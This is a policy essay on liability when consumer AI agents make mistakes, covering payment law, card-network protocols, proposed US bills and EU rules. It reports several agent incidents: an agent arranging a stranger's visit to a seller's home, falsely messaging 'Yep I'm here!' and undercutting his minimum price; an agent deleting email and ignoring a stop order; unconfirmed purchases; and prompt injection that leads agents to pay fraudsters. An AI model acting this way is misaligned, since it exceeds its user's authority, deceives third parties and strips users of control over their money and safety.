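For debit cards and bank transfers, the law generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer her card or code. Under the official interpretation, a customer who lets a relative use her card is fully liable even if the relative spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Credit card law protects her only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card but told him not to charge fuel for certain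 flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for those flights, and a federal appeals court made the company pay because he appeared to the fuel sellers to have permission.

Legislators wrote these rules with human helpers in mind, and an agent is not legally a person. A bank could argue instead that the agent is just a tool and that the owner made the payment herself. Either way, handing over her credentials weakens her claim. The table shows the most likely treatment of a card payment under American rules, though courts could decide the uncertain cases differently.

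| What happens | Likely treatment | Main way to recover the money |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals her card number from a shop | Unauthorised | Refund from her bank, above any legal limit on her share |
| A hostile message makes the agent reveal her card number, and a thief uses it | Probably unauthorised | Refund from her bank |
| A hostile message makes the agent itself pay a fraudster | Unclear, and the bank may say she authorised it | On a credit card, a dispute if the goods never arrive |
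| The agent misunderstands her and buys the wrong item | Probably authorised | The shop's returns policy |
| The agent orders correctly and the shop sends something else | Authorised, but a billing error on a credit card | A dispute through the card company |

The second and third cases could involve the same message and the same loss, yet she might get a refund in only one of them. Few users would know this when deciding what access to give an agent.

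British scam refunds might not help an agent's owner either. They don't cover card payments, and Frontier Economics defines an authorised push payment (APP) scam as one in which "a consumer is manipulated, deceived or persuaded into authorising a payment". If a hostile message deceives the agent while its owner is asleep, she could struggle to show that the fraudster deceived her rather than the agent.

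In September 2026 a group of international banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, warned that customers who authorise an AI to make purchases may have to pay if it misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. The banks also said that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Banks would save money if customers bore these losses, so their reading of the law isn't neutral. But Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, also calls the legal protections "murky".

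The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, says in a white paper that payments made by AI agents may expose new gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It does not call for immediate regulation and prefers early cooperation within the industry.

### The card networks' rules for agents

Card networks already give customers more protection against ordinary fraud than the law requires. Visa and Mastercard normally waive even the $50 that a cardholder might legally owe. But this protection covers only unauthorised payments, so the same difficulty remains with agents.

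Visa's and Mastercard's new systems for agents mostly deal with identity and consent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop tell a recognised agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which links a registered agent to a cardholder, was already processing pilot payments in several countries, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the user authorised. Electronic Payments International reports that the two networks and the payments company Ant International have proposed shared principles for identifying agents, but that each will keep making its own decisions.

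Shared technical rules are still in draft. EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card standards, published a framework for agent payments in September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of that month. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the framework concentrates on purchases where the user's intent "needs to be managed over time". An agent that waits for a price to fall before buying would be an example.

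Identifying the agent doesn't settle who pays when a genuine agent buys the wrong thing for a genuine customer. A record of the customer's instructions could help either side. If she set a $50 limit and the agent spent $400, the record supports her. If she told it to buy "whatever sells the car fastest", the record might help the shop or the bank refuse a refund.

In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, 48% of banks allowed AI transactions by default and checked them afterwards, while 31% blocked them unless explicitly allowed, according to American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*. If banks became liable for agents' mistakes without better ways to recognise them, more would probably block these transactions.

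A fairer split might follow the British model but also make the agent's provider bear a share of the loss. The provider can see the hostile message and how the agent responded, which the bank's records don't show. The receiving bank can see the suspicious account. Requiring both to contribute would give each a reason to improve its own checks. The rule would need to distinguish an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. Otherwise, anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the agent. Having the provider save a spending limit and a short written instruction before the agent starts would settle many of these disputes.

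## Incident reports and surveys from consumer agents

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, which Meta also owns. Within a day, a stranger came to his building in Toronto to collect a keyboard that Robb didn't know he had sold. This is the best documented of the few public incidents involving consumer agents, and it closely resembles the imagined car sale.

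### The keyboard sale

Muse negotiated with the buyer, agreed to a price that Robb considered too low, gave out his address and arranged a pickup. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of Muse's own account of the evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name, and Robb heard about the visit late that night. An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong, but EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) says that the Guardian reviewed the messages and also reported a wait of about 20 minutes.

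Robb had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He thought Muse would still ask before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he went through the records with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing his address. The permission named only the tool, so Robb had to work out for himself that an agent that can send messages can also make a deal, reveal an address and invite someone round.

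Meta first responded through David Singleton, an executive at its AI lab, who said that Meta's earlier investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this did not settle what had happened to Robb. Singleton's statement does show that Meta had already investigated similar complaints less than three weeks after Muse's public release. After its review, Meta found "no breach of privacy controls".

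Meta and Robb can both be right, because his settings allowed the messages but he never meant to allow the visit. That is more worrying than a software fault, which Meta could repair, because these controls would presumably have allowed the same thing for any seller who made the same choice. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. That should help somewhat, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best prompt design still approved 24% of unsafe requests.

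Several of Muse's safeguards were in place that evening, but they did not cover a Marketplace message about a sale. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Meta requires it to get fresh approval for every purchase, even at shops where the user has linked an account and stored a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse could therefore invite a stranger to Robb's home without asking him, although it would have needed his approval to buy a $5 cable. Robb's standing permission probably satisfied Sentinel too, since it counted as an existing policy.

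Muse made a different kind of error when it replied that Robb was at home. It had permission to reply but no basis for that claim, so a clearer permission prompt would not have prevented the error.

### An expert's deleted email

Robb knows consumer technology well but doesn't specialize in AI safety, as Summer Yue does. She directs research at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she described in posts on X how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, even though she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed.

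The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test mailbox. Her real mailbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to handle at once. OpenClaw then replaced the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, which by Yue's account lost her instruction. She messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

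Yue called this a rookie mistake. Her expertise did not prevent it, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that people with advanced computing skills were no better at noticing a compromised agent. But her expertise probably limited the damage. She was watching, recognised the problem quickly and knew how to stop the program, whereas many users would have done none of these things.

### Two errors with money

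Muse made a separate mistake with another item Robb was selling. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the error without commenting further. The confusion over Robb's permissions can't explain this mistake, because he had given a precise instruction.

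Muse's purchase approvals could not have caught this error either, because they apply when money leaves the user's account. A seller who accepts too little loses money without making a payment.

The other case involves Operator, the OpenAI agent that people supervised in Tang's study. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery charges and a tip, without asking him. OpenAI's policy required Operator to request confirmation before a purchase, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards had failed. The policy relied on the model to make that request. ChatGPT Wallet now requires a check such as Face ID before each payment, and the model can't skip it.

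### Whether Muse read private messages

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, reported in September that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that this feature is "entirely opt-in". A user would have to turn on a Mac setting called Full Disk Access and connect Messages to Muse. Aten said he had done neither.

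Reece (2026), a software developer, tested part of Meta's explanation in *Muse privacy and trust*. He added code to his own Mac app that tried to read the file where Messages keeps its texts, and the operating system blocked it. When he tried to reach the file through another program, a warning appeared that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse had invented its explanation about notifications, and he was "pretty confident" that it doesn't read the file without permission.

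That is good evidence about the file, but Aten complained about notifications, which Reece did not test. In November, Reuters reported that in tests on Android phones, Muse used its access to notifications to retrieve the text of messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), Muse did not need a direct connection to Signal. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Reuters also described a different method on Macs, which Apple had since restricted. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

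The Reuters tests make Aten's account more plausible but don't prove it. They also suggest the problem may be the same as Robb's. A user who lets an assistant see notifications may not realise that this includes the text of private messages. Some Meta employees had not expected Muse to use its permissions in these ways, so it is unreasonable to expect ordinary users to foresee this.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't fully solve this, because the agent has already seen the data, as Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips. The people who wrote the messages also have no say in whether their friend's agent reads them.

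### Which arrangements would have helped

| Incident | Safeguard in place | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse arranges a visit | Default policy, which Robb had loosened, and a supervisory agent | A default that requires approval for each meeting |
| Muse suggests a price $100 too low | Robb's stated minimum and a supervisory agent | Software that compares every offer with the minimum |
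| OpenClaw deletes email | An instruction in the conversation | A default that lets the agent read email but not delete it |
| Operator buys eggs | A default policy that the model had to follow | A payment service that waits for the user's approval |
| Muse reads messages (disputed) | Permissions on the device and in Muse | An operating system that asks separately about message text |

Default policies work well here if software enforces them so that the agent can't forget or ignore them. Robb's case needed only one question, such as "Can this buyer collect the keyboard from your home at 9 p.m.?" He could have answered that correctly without knowing anything about AI. One question per sale is unlikely to cause approval fatigue.

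It is easy to write the right rule after an accident, but a provider that added a prompt for every mishap in the news would soon have an agent that asked about everything, and users would go back to choosing "Allow Always". Providers need to identify the few consequences that matter most, such as meeting a stranger or deleting something permanently, and have the agent ask before actions that would lead to them.

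A better supervisory agent might also have stopped several of these errors. It could have detected that nothing in Muse's records supported the claim that Robb was at home. In Yue's case, it could have kept its own copy of her instruction, separate from the agent's shortened one. It might still have allowed the keyboard sale. Anthropic found that most of its checker's misses came from assuming the user had agreed to something, and Robb's standing permission would make that mistake more likely.

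Certification would have helped only if the tests resembled real use. Yue had informally tested the agent on a small mailbox for weeks, and it passed. Platform review would have helped even less, because no malicious add-on was involved and reviewers could not have learned from an app's code that one seller had misunderstood a setting. Platforms were more useful after approval. On 2 October Apple said it would introduce new Mac controls because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

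Insurers would have had little reason to act. The harms were a poor price, some expensive eggs, deleted email, a bad rating and a stranger at the door. Most of these are too small for a claim, and some have no obvious monetary value. Refund rules for payments would have helped only with the eggs, if at all.

### What a handful of incidents can show

These incidents prove that certain failures can happen, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. Suppose people gave Muse 20 million tasks in its first six weeks and five incidents became public. If every incident became public, the rate was 1 in 4 million tasks. If only 1 in 1,000 did, there were 5,000 incidents and the rate was 1 in 4,000. Meta may know which rate is closer to the truth, but it has not published the number of tasks or complaints.

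Striking incidents, such as a stranger outside someone's home, get more publicity. Even a loss that didn't happen can make a headline, as with The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. An agent that accepts $30 too little for a bicycle will not make the news, and the seller may never find out.

The people in these stories are unusual too. Robb, Aten and Fowler all write or make videos about technology, and Yue's job made her story interesting to reporters. Their experience shows that knowledgeable people can be caught unprepared, but it doesn't show that they are at more risk than others. Someone with no audience may have had the same experience and told only a few friends.

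### What consumers say about shopping agents

Surveys reach people who never post about their agents, but they measure opinions rather than harm. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports the results of a Vogue Business survey of consumers about AI and shopping.

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that knew their tastes and past purchases | 31% |
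| Trust recommendations and summaries from AI chatbots | 24% |
| Would not share card details | 72% |
| Would withhold browsing history | 46% |
| Would not provide location data | 40% |

Most of the people surveyed had no experience of shopping for clothes or cosmetics with AI, so they were judging something they had not tried. Sataua doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how Vogue Business found them. Readers interested in fashion may enjoy choosing clothes more than most people do, and might be more willing to let an agent buy printer ink. The 31% therefore roughly indicates attitudes to shopping for clothes, but is a poor estimate for the public or for other goods.

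Actual use looks lower than 31% by one measure. Muse had 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in October, equal to about 3% of adults there, and many account holders had bought nothing. But Muse was only six weeks old, and people can use other shopping agents.

More than a quarter of engaged Muse users have bought something through it. These users chose to install an agent, so they were probably more willing than the survey's respondents to let one shop for them from the start. They also approve each purchase, which is much less of a commitment than "outsourcing" shopping. Someone who told the survey they would refuse to share card details could still use Muse without contradicting that answer, because its payment service, Link, hides the real card number.

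Growth figures can also mislead. Traffic to retail websites from AI assistants and chatbots rose by 693% in the 2025 holiday season, according to a Reuters report that Sataua cites. This figure counts visits, whether or not they led to a purchase, and includes people who clicked a chatbot's link and then did their own shopping. Such a large percentage rise is also much easier to reach from a small starting point. Total online spending grew by 6.8% in the same season.

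None of these figures measures whether people can judge what they are agreeing to. Robb trusted Muse enough to try it and had more experience with new technology than most users, but he still misunderstood one setting. A more useful survey would show people the "Allow Always" prompt and ask what accepting it would let the agent do, including whether the agent could give their address to a stranger.

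## What current and proposed laws require of each party

When Robb clicked "Allow Always", he took on a risk he did not understand. Whether anyone else has a legal duty to protect users from such a risk depends on where the users live and what they lose. In the United States, the duties that best fit the problem exist only in a bill. In the European Union, a stricter liability law applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not cover most financial losses.

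### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to reintroduce it.

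The June draft of the bill, which Senator Warner's office published as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would give people a right to use an agent on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. At present, a platform may be able to refuse agents. In March 2026, a federal court provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts, even though the account holders had sent it there, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The case then went to an appeals court. Under the bill, the customers' permission would generally be enough if the agent's provider had registered with the FTC. Platforms below the size threshold, such as a small car marketplace, could still ban agents.

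Under Senator Warner's draft, an agent would owe its user duties of loyalty and care. It could not benefit at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, protect her data, and keep records she can see. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as also covering a platform's own assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa.

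The user could not waive these duties by contract or by "any form of user consent". This ban on waivers is the bill's most valuable feature for people who can't judge risks. If the bill had applied to the keyboard sale, Meta could not have relied on Robb's click alone. The FTC would still have had to decide whether a user who lets an agent send messages should reasonably expect it to arrange a visit.

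### How the FTC would enforce it

The draft puts the duties on the agent, which is software and can't pay damages. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agent comply, and is liable for "a pattern or practice of violations". A provider with reasonable safeguards might therefore not be fined for a single sale that breaks the rules, although another clause appears to let the FTC remove a provider from the register for one violation.

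Small harms to many users could be much more expensive for the provider. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, and the maximum for knowingly breaking an FTC rule is over $50,000 per violation. If one fault cost 100,000 users $20 each, the fine could far exceed their combined loss of $2 million. The threat of such fines would give providers a reason to prevent losses that few users would notice or sue over.

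The checks before an agent gets access are weaker. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft does not clearly require the provider to wait for the result. By the end of that period, the evaluators could easily be judging an old version of the agent.

Under the draft, a certificate from a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies, so the FTC would need evidence to overcome it. The certifier would have to publish its standards and reassess agents periodically. It couldn't get most of its revenue from any single provider or large platform, though it could earn 40% from Meta and 40% from OpenAI. The draft would let providers choose and pay their certifiers, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

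Under the bill, people who run their own agents would count as providers, so they would be responsible for oversight even though the bill is meant to protect them. Summer Yue, for example, would have had to register before her OpenClaw agent could use a large platform's interface, and to take reasonable measures to make it comply with duties owed to herself.

### Who pays for an honest mistake

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected. The bill has no rules for dividing such a loss among the customer, seller, platform and provider, or for when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract.

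The draft creates a working group on agents' fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake", but the group's job is to prevent harm to businesses and the government. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue under the Act. They could still bring state-law claims, such as negligence, where those claims don't conflict with the Act.

### Ferguson's case for existing law

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thinks new laws are premature. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that existing consumer protection and product liability law should come first. He also accused companies of talking about agents as if they were people to avoid liability, arguing that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

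Existing law can apply to some AI companies. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, reportedly covering agents' safety controls and how the companies handle consumer data.

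But Ferguson was responding mainly to incidents in which companies' agents hacked outside systems during tests. In those incidents, the company had given the agent its task. When an agent sells a car, the car's owner gives the instruction, so the comparison with a tool could count against her.

The unfairness test that the FTC applied to the app stores raises a similar problem, because a provider could argue that a user who clicked "Allow Always" could reasonably have avoided the harm by clicking something else. In 2024 Ferguson himself objected to an FTC case against the AI company Rytr partly because he thought the agency had not met this test. The FTC would have a stronger case if a provider promised to ask before every purchase and then didn't, since that would be deceptive.

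Compensation is also harder to get than it was in the cases about children's purchases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the legal power the FTC had used to get refunds from Amazon. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, and the AI AGENT Act would treat its duties as such a rule. The current limit on refunds is a good reason to think existing law is not enough.

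Some experts also doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that FTC law and state tort law could both apply, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

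### Other American bills and a Californian law

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make agents' developers and operators liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said his bill would hold companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a user who did not understand the danger would probably not be liable. But a court might treat a warning she clicked through as proof that she knew the risk.

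Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help people harmed by someone else's agent, who did not choose the agent or see its settings. Both the CLAIM Act and the AI AGENT Act would have to be reintroduced to survive past the end of this Congress.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This helps a user who sues her provider, but it can also work against her. If the buyer sues the car owner because her agent described the car as accident-free, she can't argue that the agent made the claim on its own.

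### The EU's AI Act and personal use

The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which it calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The definition of deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the car owner has no duty to oversee her agent. That is sensible, since she could not do it well, but the Act does not require anyone else to provide her with a professional overseer.

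Her agent probably isn't high-risk either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. The Act will require a competent overseer when a bank uses AI to assess someone's creditworthiness, but not when a person asks an agent to pick a loan. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules, including the bank's duty, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

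The Act imposes duties on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, but those duties address large-scale dangers and would not cover a low price for one car. Providers must also design AI systems to let people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. In Europe, that rule might have helped the keyboard buyer who received the message "Yep I'm here!", but it would not have helped Robb.

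### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were careful, and they can't exclude that liability by contract. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A victim normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm. But a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, which helps users who can't examine an agent themselves.

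The directive covers only some kinds of harm, however.

| What a defective agent does | Whether the directive covers the loss |
|---|---|
| Permanently deletes family photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Gives out the owner's address, and a visitor injures her | Covers injury, but she may struggle to link it to the defect |
| Sends her registration document to a thief | Not the loss of privacy by itself |
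| Sells her car for €900 too little | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Buys a €400 package instead of one advertisement | No, for the same reason |

The deletion of Yue's email is the only publicised incident with Muse, OpenClaw or Operator that fits the directive well, and it does so only if Yue did not use the mailbox for work.

The start date may also cause disputes. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and Dots reached the European Economic Area about a week earlier. A later version with substantial changes would probably count as a new product, but courts will have to decide how much change is enough when a provider updates its agent every few weeks.

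### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

European consumer law assumes that a person decides to buy. In a July 2026 paper for the think tank CERRE, summarised in its *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the law professor Christoph Busch examines what happens when an agent decides instead. For example, EU law requires online shoppers to acknowledge explicitly that they must pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them. If it can't, a consumer might not be bound by a mistaken purchase, but shops would have a good reason to turn agents away.

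Busch also finds that EU law protects consumers, but not the agents acting for them, from deceptive website designs. When an agent buys the wrong product, existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the seller should share the loss. Shoppers can return most goods bought online within 14 days. This limits the damage from some mistakes, but it does not help a consumer whose agent sells their car for too little.

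He wants lawmakers to settle first whether contracts made by agents are valid, and then to have companies build information, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use. He also proposes lighter rules for agents that ask the user before every step. Protocols could make price and return terms easy for an agent to check, but they can't determine who should bear a loss. Lighter rules for agents that ask first also need care, because users often approve unsafe requests.

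The planned Digital Fairness Act, which CERRE expected in the third quarter of 2026, could address these gaps. After the European Commission proposes it, the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need human approval, and test the agent before release.

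The framework also asks them to support "end-user responsibility", partly by telling people what the agent can do. This information is useful, but the experiments on permission prompts suggest that it would not make most users good judges of risk. The framework creates no new right to compensation, so a harmed user would have to rely on Singapore's existing law.

### When many parties share the duty

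A common objection is that when a duty is spread over many companies, none of them takes responsibility for it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. One company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the add-on, and each may lack information that the others hold. The duties on these companies are also uneven.

| Party | American law now | AI AGENT Act, if passed | EU law |
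|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must not deceive users or treat them unfairly, and may face negligence or product claims | Must register and take reasonable measures to keep its agent loyal and careful | Liable for injury, property damage and data loss from a defective agent |
| Large platform the agent visits | May be able to refuse the agent | Must admit registered agents on fair terms | No general duty to admit agents |
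| Certifier | No duty to certify consumer agents | Must publish standards and reassess agents | No required role for most consumer agents |
| Insurer | No duty to cover or inspect agents | None | None |
| End user | May answer for harm her agent does to others | No duty to oversee it, unless she runs it herself | No duty under the AI Act to oversee it in personal use |

The Product Liability Directive addresses the objection well for the losses it covers. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them. Suppose four companies are equally responsible for destroying data that costs €1,200 to recover. If each owed only its own share, the user would have to pursue four claims of €300, which few people would do. Under the directive, she can claim €1,200 from the company that is easiest to sue and leave that company to recover €900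 from the others.

American states differ on this, and many have limited the rule. The AI AGENT Act partly avoids the problem by making one company, the provider, the FTC's main target. It also requires the user's specific permission before her agent passes its authority to another company's AI, which would then owe her the same duties, but this requirement relies on another permission prompt.

Several responsible parties can still be useful because each sees things the others do not. The problem is worst when each can blame another and the user has to work out which one is right. According to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS, companies can agree among themselves who will pay, but those contracts do not bind consumers.

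### Whether regulators can keep up

The other main objection is that regulators lack the staff and expertise to monitor agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments are struggling to make the necessary investment, and that the AI Act could delay action by splitting responsibility between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. They also consider occasional inspections poorly suited to agents.

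The AI AGENT Act's registration system would probably face the same difficulty. If 2,000 companies registered at once and each evaluation took 40 hours, the FTC would need roughly 90 people working on nothing else to finish within 180 days. The agency has had somewhat more than 1,000 employees in recent years. Individuals who run their own agents would add many more registrations. The FTC could pass the work to certifiers, but then it would need to check the certifiers.

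Goodman also raises a technical problem. The draft depends on knowing what an agent did and why, but nobody can yet reliably record an agent's reasons. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether an agent that picks a platform's own product is disloyal or has misread what its user wanted.

Individual cases are hard to judge, but a regulator doesn't always need to know an agent's reasons. It could compare what thousands of users' agents chose with the alternatives available at the time. If Meta's agent regularly sold cars on Facebook Marketplace for less than independent agents got for similar cars, the FTC would have grounds to investigate. No single seller could find that pattern, and few would sue over it.

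Political independence may be harder to obtain than data. Goodman points out that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A president could therefore pressure the FTC to spare a favoured provider or deregister a rival. Letting harmed users sue would reduce this risk for losses large enough to notice, but users would still depend on the FTC for smaller ones.
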